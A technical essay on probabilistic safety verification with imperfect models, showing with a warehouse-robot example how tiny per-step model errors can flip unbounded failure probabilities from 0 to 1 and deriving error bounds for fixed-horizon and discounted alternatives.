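# Discounted and Fixed-Horizon Failure Probabilities in Safety Verification with Imperfect Models

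## Why can a tiny model error ruin an unbounded safety guarantee?

Safety verification means trying to show by calculation, and not only by testing, that a system stays out of the states its designers regard as unsafe. When the system or its surroundings behave randomly, it is rarely possible to show this with certainty. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues, 2021) describes the task in that case as formally quantifying a probability. The most basic property of this kind is that the system never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs.

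A verifier, the program or procedure that does the calculation, works from a model, which is a mathematical description of how the system moves from one state to the next. Models contain errors, and an error of any size above zero, even one part in a billion, can change the probability of ever failing from 0 to 1. For many other quantities, a small error in the model produces only a small error in the answer.

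### A delivery robot

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, uses the example of a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must avoid collisions with workers and other robots. A simplified version of that robot has two states, *working* and *collided*, and each step is one delivery round. At the start of each round, a working robot chooses either the main corridor, which is fenced off from people and forklifts, or the shortcut, which it shares with them. Suppose the corridor never leads to a collision and the shortcut leads to one with probability 1 in 1,000 per round. A robot that has collided stays collided.

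Those probabilities make up the transition model, or kernel, which gives the probability of each next state from each current state and action. States, actions and a transition model together form a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always take the corridor". Fixing a policy leaves no choices, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has only states and the probabilities of moving between them. Under the policy "always take the shortcut", the chain moves from *working* to *collided* with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays in *working*.

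### Where the model comes from

Someone has to estimate the warehouse owner's figure of 1 in 1,000 by watching several thousand rounds and counting. Chatterjee (2011) starts from this difficulty in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, noting that most of the theory assumes exact transition probabilities, while in practice people only estimate them through observation.

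*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from a world model (a description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification and a verifier. Engineers can sometimes write a good world model by hand. The paper gives the example of aircraft controllers, where the operating environment is known or controllable. For systems that deal directly with human users, the economy or a fragile ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough model by hand, and they conclude that a machine will have to learn or generate it. The guarantee therefore depends most on a learned model in the settings where that model is hardest to check.

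Later work still starts from a model of the system. *Safeguarded AI*, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has scaled back its original aim of building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified "gatekeepers". In the programme's current thesis, Ammann still argues that one must model a system before one can verify it. The programme also plans run-time monitors that check incoming observations against the model, which are useful only because the model may be wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction. In robotics, *No Free Checker* (2026) surveys verifiers that use a learned world model to judge whether the robot can still avoid failure from its current state.

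Yu (2026) warns in *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions. The warning concerns how whole systems behave in practice, but a version of it can be proved mathematically for the probability of ever failing.

Model error can come from the verification method as well as from data. Verifiers often cannot compute with a continuous system directly, so they divide its states into finitely many cells and analyse the resulting Markov model, a procedure that Lavaei and colleagues survey. This finite model differs slightly from the original system even when that system is known exactly, and the problem described below applies to it too.

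### Definitions

Let A be the set of safe states, and let X_n be the state after n steps under a fixed policy. The first failure time τ is the smallest n ≥ 0 for which X_n lies outside A, or ∞ if there is no such n. We can use τ to define three probabilities.

- The unbounded failure probability is p_∞ = Pr(τ < ∞), the probability that the system ever fails.
- The fixed-horizon failure probability is p_N = Pr(τ ≤ N), the probability that it fails within N steps.
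- The discounted failure probability is p_γ = E[γ^τ], the expected value of γ^τ, with γ^τ counted as 0 if failure never happens. The discount factor γ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so a failure at step 10 has weight γ^10. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the number of steps over which this quantity mainly looks ahead.

All three depend on the starting state x, written p_∞(x) where it matters.

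Take the robot that always uses the shortcut. It survives n rounds with probability 0.999^n, so p_100 = 1 − 0.999^100, or about 0.095. With γ = 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 rounds, summing γ^k times the probability of a first collision in round k gives

p_γ = 0.001γ / (1 − 0.999γ) ≈ 0.090.

And p_∞ = 1, because 0.999^n shrinks to zero. A robot that takes this shortcut for ever will collide with probability 1.

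The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities of any single event under the two. For distributions over a finite set of states, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries (half their L1 distance). The per-step model error δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the true next-state distribution and the modelled one. If δ = 0.001, the modelled probability of any next-step event is within 0.001 of the true probability. This is about as strong an accuracy guarantee as one could ask of a learned model, but it covers only one step at a time.

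### The leak

If the robot always takes the corridor, a working robot stays working with probability 1 in the true chain. In the learned chain, it stays working with probability 1 − δ and collides with probability δ. The next-state distributions from *working* are (1, 0) and (1 − δ, δ), and half their L1 distance is (δ + δ)/2 = δ. The two chains have the same transitions from *collided*, so the per-step model error is δ.

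The probability of eventual failure, p_∞, is 0 in the true chain but 1 in the learned chain, because the learned chain's probability of surviving n rounds is (1 − δ)^n, which tends to 0 for every δ above 0. The table is based on one round every ten minutes.

| Per-step model error δ | Mean time to collision in the learned chain | Learned p_∞ | True p_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 1,000 rounds (a week) | 1 | 0 |
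| 10^−6 | 1 million rounds (19 years) | 1 | 0 |
| 10^−9 | 1 billion rounds (19,000 years) | 1 | 0 |

Making the model a million times more accurate moves the collision it wrongly predicts from next week to long after the warehouse is gone, but p_∞ stays the same. It drops to 0 only when δ is exactly 0.

The result depends on the order of two limits. The learned chain fails within N rounds with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For any fixed N, this goes to 0 as the model error δ shrinks. But the unbounded failure probability is the limit as N goes to infinity with δ fixed, and that limit is 1 for every positive δ, however small.

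Chatterjee uses this same two-state chain as a counterexample. The reverse case, in which the real corridor has a gap in its fence and the learned model omits it, is more alarming. The true collision probability is δ per round, but the model puts it at 0, so the verifier certifies p_∞ = 0 for a robot that will collide with probability 1. Someone who knows only that the model is accurate to within δ cannot tell this case from one in which the certificate is correct, so they can conclude only that the true p_∞ lies between 0 and 1.

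Two reasonable estimates from the same records can differ by only about one ten-thousandth and still give opposite values of p_∞. Suppose the owner records 10,000 corridor rounds without a collision. Simple counting puts the collision probability at 0, so p_∞ = 0. Laplace's rule, a standard correction that adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, puts it at 1/10,002, so p_∞ = 1. The records aren't enough to determine which is right, since a true collision rate of 3 in 10,000 would still produce a collision-free run of that length about 5% of the time. Many neural networks end in a softmax layer, which, like Laplace's rule, gives every listed outcome a positive probability. If such a network predicts the robot's next state and *collided* is on its list, a verifier that takes the output literally will find p_∞ = 1 for every policy, whatever the actual risk in the warehouse.

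### The general argument

Tkachev and Abate (2012) show in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* that the leak is not limited to two-state chains. Their argument, meant to explain why error bounds for finite-horizon verification do not simply extend to an infinite horizon, covers any Markov process that has a chance of staying safe forever.

Write u(x) = 1 − p_∞(x) for the probability of staying safe for ever from state x. Suppose the safety problem is non-trivial, meaning that u(x) is above 0 for at least one starting state. (If it is 0 everywhere, there is no unbounded guarantee to lose.)

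It follows that the supremum of u over all starting states is exactly 1. Tkachev and Abate get this from a fixed-point property of u, but a direct argument is just as short. Let c be the supremum. To stay safe for ever, the system must stay safe for n steps and then stay safe for ever from wherever it has arrived, so

u(x) ≤ c · Pr(τ > n).

As n grows, Pr(τ > n) decreases to u(x), so in the limit u(x) ≤ c · u(x). If c were less than 1, u(x) would be 0 for every x, contrary to the assumption. So if long-run safety has positive probability from some state, there are starting states from which its probability is arbitrarily close to 1.

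Next comes the perturbation. Take any probability distribution ν that puts some weight outside the safe set, and mix a little of it into the true kernel P:

P^δ(x, ·) = (1 − δ) P(x, ·) + δ ν(·).

At each step, the process moves as before with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ it jumps to a state drawn from ν, regardless of its current state. Tkachev and Abate measure the distance between the two kernels in operator norm, which is the most that swapping one kernel for the other can change the one-step expected value of a function with values between −1 and 1. For such a function f, the change is δ times the difference between the average of f under ν and its average under the original kernel. These averages differ by at most 2, so the operator norm of the difference between the kernels is at most 2δ. Total variation distance is half this norm, so the per-step model error in total variation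 is at most δ.

From every safe state, the mixed process leaves the safe set A in the next step with probability at least δ·ν(outside A). It therefore stays safe for n steps with probability at most (1 − δ·ν(outside A))^n. This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the mixed process eventually fails with probability 1 from every starting state. Its safety function is zero everywhere, while the supremum of the original u is 1. The two safety functions therefore differ by 1 in supremum norm (the largest gap over all starting states), however small δ is.

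A gap of 1 in supremum norm means that the failure probability rises to 1 from 0, or from values arbitrarily close to 0, at the starting states that looked safest. Other states can change less. For example, a state from which the original process fails with probability 0.4 moves from 0.4 to 1.

The choice of ν hardly matters, as long as it gives collision some probability. Putting all its weight on *collided* gives back the leak. If ν is instead uniform over a million warehouse states, only one of which is a collision, the leak rate is a millionth of δ, but p_∞ is still 1. Every model with a useful unbounded guarantee therefore has models arbitrarily close to it in which the guarantee fails completely. So no general bound on the error in p_∞ that depends only on δ can shrink to zero as δ does.

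### Impossible and merely improbable transitions

The argument shows that *some* nearby model destroys the guarantee, not that every nearby model does. In the destructive cases, a transition has probability exactly zero in one model and above zero in the other. This difference matters because an endless run gives even a very unlikely event endless chances to happen. If collision is the only failure and has the same probability at every step, raising that probability from 0 to 10^−6 moves p_∞ from 0 to 1, while raising it further to 2 × 10^−6 leaves p_∞ at 1.

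Chatterjee makes this exact for systems with finitely many states. Call two models structurally equivalent if they allow the same transitions and differ only in the probabilities of those transitions. Let ε be the largest difference between corresponding transition probabilities, η the smallest positive transition probability in the first model, and |S| the number of states. The difference between the two models' long-run probabilities is then at most

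(1 + ε/η)^(2|S|) − 1,

which does go to 0 as ε does. The result covers MDPs and even games between two players, and the leak shows that the assumption of structural equivalence cannot go.

With 100 states and η = 0.01, an error of ε = 10^−6 gives a useful bound of about 0.02, but an error of 10^−4 gives a vacuous bound above 6. The bound depends on the error *relative to* the rarest transition, so it is weakest for systems whose dangerous transitions are very rare, which are the systems people most want to certify.

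Chatterjee defends the assumption of structural equivalence by arguing that engineers typically know which variables a step can change and are unsure only of the probabilities. That seems right for a communication protocol or a circuit, but the argument is much less convincing for a learned world model. Delgrange describes a robot that has trained on the main corridor and then discovers a rarely visited shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the prediction is false because the training data did not include the forklift traffic there. The model omits the possibility of a collision on that route, so it violates structural equivalence.

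A mismatch in possible transitions makes p_∞ jump when the extra transition lets the system leave an absorbing set, a set of states it otherwise never leaves. Other mismatches may do no damage. For a related quantity, there is already a way to check whether a model is fragile in this sense. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2026) studies a number between 0 and 1 that measures how differently two states of a Markov chain behave. In its opening example, two pairs of states both start at distance 0.05. Under a small perturbation of the transition probabilities, one distance grows in proportion and the other jumps to 1. This distance is closely related to p_∞ because it is itself the probability of eventually reaching a certain set of states in a larger chain. The paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether the distance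 is continuous at a given model. A verifier can use such a test to detect that an answer is fragile, but not to determine which side of the jump the real system is on.

### Two replacements

One way to avoid this problem is to compute p_N, which counts only failures within a fixed number of steps, instead of the probability of ever failing. Dalrymple and colleagues use a fixed number of steps in a small example of a guarantee that allows for model error. Suppose the specification covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound is close to 1 for a fixed n and a small enough ε, but for any ε above 0 it falls to 0 as n grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing over an unlimited future.

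The other way is to keep the whole future and give later failures less weight, which yields p_γ. In *Discounting the future in systems theory*, de Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) brought discounting from economics, where it is standard, into the analysis of engineered systems. They argue that, in a system meant to run forever, a possible bug in the far future is less troubling than one today.

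Both replacements limit the error in the result caused by model error, with a bound that grows with N in one case and with 1/(1−γ) in the other. Results from learning theory also support them. An objective is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learnable if a learner can get an answer that is true up to a stated error with a stated confidence. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language for requirements such as "always avoid collisions", are PAC-learnable exactly when they have a finite horizon. Delgrange reports that a discounted logic is also PAC-learnable and keeps much of LTL's expressive power.

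Still, the warehouse owner asked whether the robot will ever hit someone. We can't infer from a small p_N that round N + 1 is safe. With γ = 0.99, a collision in round 500 has less than a hundredth of the weight in p_γ of a collision in round 5, though the worker is hurt just as badly. It is unclear whether we can use either number to answer the owner's question, or only a different question that is easier to answer from imperfect data.

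## How much error gets through under a fixed horizon or a discount factor?

If a model is wrong by at most δ per step, the failure probability it gives for the first N steps is wrong by at most Nδ. For a discounted failure probability, the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) replaces N, so the bound is about δ/(1−γ). Both bounds come from a coupling, which runs the true chain and the modelled chain side by side on shared randomness so that they stay in the same state for as long as possible.

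### Running the two chains together

Both chains start in the same state x and follow the same policy. The overlap of their next-state distributions is the sum, over all possible next states, of the smaller of the true and modelled probabilities. This sum equals 1 minus the total variation distance, so the overlap is at least 1 − δ.

At the next step, with probability equal to the total overlap, we draw one state from the overlap and move both chains there. Otherwise, we move each chain separately, using the probability left over in its own distribution. Each chain on its own still follows its own transition model, but the two land in the same state with probability at least 1 − δ. In the corridor example, both robots keep working with probability 1 − δ, and with probability δ the true robot keeps working while the modelled one collides.

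Repeat this until the chains first land in different states, and call that step σ. Since they part with probability at most δ at each step, they are still together after N steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^N. Until they part they visit the same states, so they can disagree about whether a failure happens within N steps only if σ ≤ N. Writing p̂_N for the modelled value, we get

|p_N − p̂_N| ≤ Pr(σ ≤ N) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)^N ≤ Nδ.

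The discounted case needs one more observation. Let τ and τ̂ be the two first failure times. If either chain fails before step σ, both fail at the same step, and γ^τ equals γ^τ̂. If neither does, both weights lie between 0 and γ^σ, so they differ by at most γ^σ. The expected value of γ^σ is largest when the chains part as early as they can, with probability exactly δ at each step, and then

|p_γ − p̂_γ| ≤ Σ γ^k (1 − δ)^(k−1) δ = γδ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) ≤ γδ / (1 − γ),

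where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, both bounds hold for every policy.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved the same fixed-horizon bound for any property, not only failure, that the first k steps settle, such as "the robot returns to its charger before step 50". They also interpret the bound as a limit on how well an observer can tell the two chains apart. Suppose someone chooses one of the chains by tossing a coin and shows an observer k steps of it. The observer's best possible guess about which chain it was is right with probability 1/2 plus half the total variation distance between the two k-step records. With δ = 0.0001 and k = 100, that is at most 50.5%. A large difference in how often the chains fail within 100 steps would let the observer guess better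 than this, so the difference must be small.

### How large the bounds get

The leak from the previous section attains both bounds. Its true failure probabilities are 0, while the learned chain has p_N = 1 − (1 − δ)^N and p_γ = γδ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)). So no smaller bound that depends only on δ and the horizon can hold for all systems. Bian and Abate use essentially the same chain to prove that their bound is tight.

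For δ = 0.0001, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| Horizon, N or 1/(1−γ) | δ × horizon | Largest error in p_N | Discount factor γ | Largest error in p_γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.9999 | 0.50 |

Both error bounds depend mainly on the product of δ and the horizon, and they are close to that product while it is small. When the product reaches 1, the bound is about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, for p_N and about 1/2 for p_γ. For larger products, both bounds approach 1 and become vacuous. They are therefore useful only while δ is well below 1/N for p_N or 1 − γ for p_γ.

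The warehouse runs one round every ten minutes, or about 52,600 rounds a year. A model with δ = 0.0001, which would be excellent by most standards, gives an error bound of 0.995 for the probability of a collision within the year. To bring that bound down to 0.01, the owner needs δ below about 2 in 10 million.

δ also limits how low a failure probability this method can certify. Even if the model gives p̂_N = 0, the method can certify only that p_N is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. An owner who wants to promise less than a one-in-a-million chance of collision over 1,000 rounds therefore needs δ of about one in a billion.

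The real error may be far smaller on a particular system. If the model is wrong only about which bay the robot parks in, δ can be large while p_N is exactly right. Bian and Abate give an example of two states whose next steps differ widely but whose observable runs have identical probabilities.

A more careful calculation removes some of this slack. A verifier normally finds p̂_N by working backwards from the last step. In *Temporal logic control of general Markov decision processes by approximate policy refinement*, Haesaert, Soudjani and Abate (2017) include the model error in that calculation by subtracting δ at every step for a lower bound, or adding it for an upper bound, and clipping the result to between 0 and 1. Without clipping, the total correction is δ times the expected number of steps the modelled system takes before it fails or reaches the horizon.

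The shortcut robot collides with probability 1 in 1,000 per round in the model. If δ = 0.0001, the correction never exceeds 0.1, because the expected number of rounds before a collision is 1,000. The owner can conclude that the true p_N over 10,000 rounds is at least about 0.90, compared with only 0.37 from the plain coupling bound. The refinement doesn't help with the corridor robot, which never collides in the model. Its upper bound rises by δ in every round and reaches 1 if the horizon is unlimited. The refinement therefore helps to prove that a dangerous policy is dangerous, but owners usually want to prove that a policy is safe.

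### The simulation lemma

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy from rewards, has an older bound of this kind, called the simulation lemma. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to a 2002 paper by Kearns and Singh. It concerns the value of a policy, which is the expected sum of its rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right. The lemma then bounds the error in the value by

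γδ / (1 − γ)².

(Most statements of it use the L1 distance, which is 2δ, and so have an extra 2 in the denominator. If the modelled rewards are also off by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).)

The square comes from the standard proof, which compares the value of a state with the values of the states that can follow it. At each step, the model misplaces at most δ of the probability. That probability can land in a state whose value is as much as 1/(1−γ) too high or too low, so each step adds an error of up to γδ/(1−γ). Adding up these errors over the discounted future multiplies them by another 1/(1−γ).

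The error bound for a failure probability has the first factor but not the second. A system can fail for the first time only once, so a wrong turn can't change its probability of failing by more than 1. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) has a version of the lemma in which the error bound is γδ·V_max/(1−γ), where V_max is the largest possible value. For a sum of rewards, V_max is 1/(1−γ). For p_γ, the same proof works with V_max = 1 and gives the linear bound from the coupling.

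The same difference appears with fixed horizons. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the standard bound for a sum of H rewards, each between 0 and 1, is δH(H−1)/2. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) treats a run of H steps with a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, where the error from the transition model is at most Hδ. The paper also shows that if someone simulates several options and picks the one with the best predicted score, its true score falls short of the best option's by at most twice the error, since the prediction may be too high for the chosen option and too low for the best one. The same holds for an owner who picks the policy with the smallest modelled p_N.

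Luo and colleagues say the quadratic growth is why methods commonly run a learned model for only a short stretch at a time, in some cases fewer than ten steps. The problem is milder for a verifier that checks only for first failures, but such a verifier still can't run a model for much more than 1/δ steps.

Lobel and Parr give a bound that cannot be improved. They noticed that the standard proof adds another δ of misplaced probability at every step, even when less than δ is still correctly placed. Over a long horizon the misplaced total exceeds 1, which is impossible.

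They track the overlap instead. At step t, take for each state the smaller of the two chains' probabilities of being there, and add these up. The sum is 1 at the start, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of it, so after t steps it is at least (1 − δ)^t. Probability inside the overlap earns the same rewards in both chains. The rest, at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t, can earn at most 1 more per step in one chain than in the other. Weighting each step by γ^t and summing gives

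1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

as the largest possible error in the value when the rewards are right. The two-state leak attains it once again, with a reward of 1 in the first state and 0 in the second.

The improvement is large when δ exceeds 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.001, no value can be above 10,000, yet the older lemma allows an error of about 100,000. Lobel and Parr's bound is about 9,090, which is below the maximum value but still nearly useless. For small δ the two bounds nearly agree, because the older one is the tangent to the new one at δ = 0.

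Multiplying Lobel and Parr's expression by 1 − γ gives γδ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), the coupling bound for p_γ. The bounds correspond because p_γ is itself 1 − γ times a value. If failure is permanent and each step from the first failure onwards gives a reward of 1, the discounted sum is γ^τ/(1 − γ). Lobel and Parr also point out that a leak acts like extra discounting, because the leaky chain discounts the future by γ(1 − δ) per step instead of γ. With γ = 0.9999 and δ = 0.0001, this reduces the effective horizon from 10,000 steps to 5,000.

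A lemma of this kind does not need discounting if something else ends each run. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path with a Generative Model* (2026) proves one for problems in which an agent incurs a cost at every step until it reaches a goal. The guarantee requires a condition relating the model's accuracy to the policy's expected total cost, and a positive minimum cost per step. Dividing the expected total cost by that minimum gives an upper bound on the expected number of steps. This bound takes the place of 1/(1−γ), but it does not exist for a robot that is meant to run forever.

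### Errors from dividing up a continuous system

When δ comes from dividing a continuous system into cells rather than from limited data, the error in the finite chain's failure probabilities grows with the horizon in the same way.

Bian and Abate show that if any two states in the same cell have probabilities of moving to each set of cells that differ by at most ε, then the finite chain's k-step probabilities are within 1 − (1 − ε)^k of the true ones. In their example, a weather model, tomorrow's rain depends on today's rain and on the humidity, which is continuous. They calculate the chance of two rainy days in a row over the next three days. With the humidity range cut into 1,000 cells and a per-step error of 0.001, the answer is 0.3654 ± 0.003. Their theorem for this grid guarantees a per-step error of only 0.002, which would widen the range to ± 0.006. The exact answer is 0.3658, so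 the actual error is about 0.0004.

Keeping the error fixed over a longer horizon requires a finer grid. *Formal Verification of Unknown Stochastic Systems via Non-parametric Estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier error bound by Soudjani and Abate. The bound is the product of the number of steps, the width of the cells, the volume of the region under study, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the next-state probabilities change as the current state changes. With ten times as many steps, the cells must be a tenth as wide to keep the same bound, which in three dimensions means a thousand times as many cells.

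The Lipschitz constant is a further difficulty if the system is unknown. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from n samples in d dimensions, and the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)). In three dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

Some abstractions simplify the system much more. *Verification of general Markov decision processes by approximate similarity relations* (2016) constructs an explicit coupling for controlled systems with continuous states and obtains an error of 1 − (1 − δ)^(N+1). The exponent is N+1 rather than N because the starting states may differ too. In one example, the heating of a two-zone office building, the simplified model leaves out both the random noise and the outside temperature. The designers accept a gap of up to 0.16 degrees between the two models, and the probability that the gap exceeds this limit at a given step is at most 0.073.

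With a δ that large, the coupling bound is already 0.53 after ten steps and indistinguishable from 1 after 200. In a simulated run of 200 steps, the gap exceeded the limit only four times, while the bound allows about 15 on average. Each time, the controller reset the simplified model to match the building. Over a run that long, the bound on the probability of at least one mismatch is no longer useful, but the bound on the expected number of mismatches still is, and that number may matter more for heating an office.

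All of this requires "close" to mean close for every event. Bian and Abate show how an apparently similar definition fails. Suppose a row of states in which the first is certain to fail at the next step, the last is certain not to, and each state's failure probability differs from its neighbour's by at most ε. Some definitions treat every neighbouring pair as close, then compare other states only by their probability of entering the row, regardless of which state they enter. Under such a definition, two states that lead to opposite ends of the row count as close, though one fails within two steps with probability 1 and the other with probability 0. Total variation distance does not treat them as close, because it compares the probabilities of all events, including "moves to the first state in the row".

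### What a longer horizon costs in data

The error in p_N stays below a target η if δ ≤ η/N, and the error in p_γ stays below η if δ ≤ η(1−γ).

Luo and colleagues begin their account of model learning with the simplest method, which is to count how often each next state follows each state and action. The error of an observed frequency typically shrinks as 1/√n for n observations, so reducing it to δ takes a number of observations proportional to 1/δ². If δ = η/N, the number needed for every state and action is proportional to N²/η², so for the same η, a horizon ten times as long needs a hundred times as much data.

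This count is higher than necessary for rare events because it assumes every outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The observed frequency of an event with probability q has a standard deviation of √(q(1−q)/n), which is small when q is close to 0. If the owner watches n rounds and sees no collision, the collision probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. So 3N/η rounds without a collision are enough, and the requirement grows only in proportion to N.

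Taking variance into account also helps when failures do occur. Suppose there are n observations of every state under the policy. The relevant error at each step is the model's error in the probability of failing in the remaining steps, averaged over the next state. This error is roughly the standard deviation of that probability across next states, divided by √n. Along a run, the squares of these N standard deviations add up, on average, to the variance of the yes-or-no outcome of whether the run fails, which is p_N(1 − p_N) and at most 1/4. N numbers whose squares add up to 1/4 can add up to at most √N/2. So to leading order the error in p_N grows as √(N/n) rather than N/√n, and the data requirement falls from N²/η² to N/η².

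The table compares the three counts for a robot with two possible outcomes per round, when the target error is η = 0.01 and the confidence level is 95%. The crude count uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability.

| Horizon N | δ needed | Crude count of rounds | Using the variance, any collision rate | If no collision occurs |
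|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−4 | 180 million | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^−5 | 18 billion | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 10^−6 | 1.8 trillion | 100 million | 3 million |

At one round every ten minutes, a single robot takes about seven months to complete 30,000 rounds and 57 years to complete 3 million. A fleet would shorten the time, provided its robots behave alike.

Variance-aware analysis can remove only one of the two factors of N from the number of rounds needed. If the true collision probability is 2η/N per round, the robot has a p_N of about 2η, twice the error the owner is willing to accept. Yet 37% of the time it will get through N/(2η) rounds without a collision, leaving the same record as a perfectly safe robot. Any method that learns from separate rounds therefore needs at least on the order of N/η rounds.

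The middle column also matches a method that uses no model. The owner could run the robot for N rounds about 9,600 times and count the runs that end in a collision, which takes about a million rounds when N = 100. For one policy that the robot already follows, the model saves little or nothing. Unlike this method, the model can assess policies the robot has never tried, but only if the data cover the states and actions those policies would use.

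That coverage may take many episodes, because a robot has to reach a state before it can learn what happens there. Luo and colleagues quote a crude upper limit for R-MAX, an algorithm that deliberately explores states it has visited too few times. Up to logarithmic factors, R-MAX needs at most |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)²) episodes to learn a model with an error of order ε, for |S| states and |A| actions. If ε has to shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, as the bound on p_γ requires, this limit grows as the fifth power of the effective horizon.

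Developers usually measure a model's average error on the data they have, not δ. Luo and colleagues describe a version of the simulation lemma that uses this average and adds a penalty that grows as the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. Both terms carry the factor 1/(1−γ)². Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) explain in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* why the average can mislead: a model can be 99% accurate overall but wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy optimised inside the model then learns to visit repeatedly. They train the model against policies chosen to expose its worst errors. In continuous-control experiments, this cut the prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. If δ fell by the same factor, the owner could extend the horizon by that factor too, from one week to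 about two.

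## What does a discounted failure probability say about a real system?

The discounted failure probability p_γ is the probability that a system fails before a random shutdown. Suppose that before every step, someone switches the system off with probability 1 − γ and otherwise lets it continue, without checking how it is doing. Let T be the number of steps it completes. To complete at least k steps it has to survive k of these draws, so Pr(T ≥ k) = γ^k. The draws have nothing to do with the system's own behaviour, so a failure that would come at step k actually happens with probability γ^k. Averaging over the first failure time τ gives

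Pr(τ ≤ T) = E[γ^τ] = p_γ.

Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) derive this identity in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* for systems meant to reach a target before they leave a safe region. A failure in the last step before shutdown must count; otherwise the result is smaller by a factor of γ.

The robot that always takes the shortcut illustrates the identity. With γ = 0.99, the robot shuts down in each round with probability 0.01, collides with probability 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, and otherwise continues. The probability that it collides before it shuts down is therefore 0.00099/0.01099, or about 0.090, which is the value of p_γ found earlier by summing.

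We can also sort the runs by when the shutdown comes. T equals N with probability (1 − γ)γ^N, and in that case the system fails in time with probability p_N. So

p_γ = Σ (1 − γ) γ^N p_N,

where the sum runs over N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discounted failure probability is therefore an average of fixed-horizon failure probabilities, and the short horizons get the most weight. With γ = 0.99 the robot completes 99 rounds on average, but half of all runs end before the 69th round and only about one in twenty gets as far as 300.

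All of this is true whatever γ stands for. Whether p_γ tells the warehouse owner anything depends on where γ came from.

### When the shutdown is real

The simplest defence of p_γ is that systems get switched off. Shwartz's *Death and Discounting* (2001) interprets the discount factor in general as a model of how long a system lasts, since a Markov decision process with discounted costs is equivalent to one that runs for a finite, random time.

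This describes the warehouse only if the chance of a shutdown is the same in every round, however long the robot has been running. Real lifetimes rarely follow this pattern, because leases end on fixed dates and machines wear out, and the difference can change the failure probability a lot. Suppose a part is certain to fail in round 200 and cause a collision. If the owner retires every robot after exactly 99 rounds, the probability of a collision is 0. If each robot instead has a constant chance of being retired in each round, with the same average lifetime, the probability is 0.99^200, or about 0.13.

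The chance of shutdown must also not depend on how dangerous the situation is. An owner who withdraws robots after near misses tends to remove them just before they would have hit someone, which makes p_γ too high. If the owner instead keeps worn robots running through the Christmas rush, when the aisles are full of people, p_γ is too low. Shutting down must itself be safe, as it is for a delivery robot but not for an aircraft in flight.

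At ten minutes a round, γ = 0.99 describes a robot that lasts about 17 hours. A robot that the owner expects to keep for a year needs a γ of about 0.99998. With a per-step model error δ of 0.0001, the error bound on p_γ is 0.0098 for γ = 0.99 and 0.84 for γ = 0.99998. With this model, a γ that matches the robot's real lifetime therefore makes the bound too loose to be useful.

An owner who doesn't know the shutdown rate could compute p_γ for several values of γ and take a weighted average. Shwartz shows that a mixture of discount factors models a process with partial information and does not, in general, model one with several time scales. In the warehouse, such a mixture describes a robot whose shutdown rate someone drew at random at the start and kept secret. The longer the robot survives, the more likely it is that the rate is low, so its remaining life expectancy grows with age.

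### When later failures count for less

The other defence is that a failure in the distant future may matter less. De Alfaro and colleagues made this case for engineered systems in 2003 with their remark about the far-off bug, and they also claimed two mathematical benefits. One is robustness to small changes in the system, which the coupling bound confirms for p_γ. The other is that a computer can calculate discounted values to any desired precision. With γ = 0.99, all failures after step 687 together contribute less than 0.001 to p_γ, so a program computing p_γ to within 0.001 can stop there for any system. Without discounting, no single stopping point works for every system.

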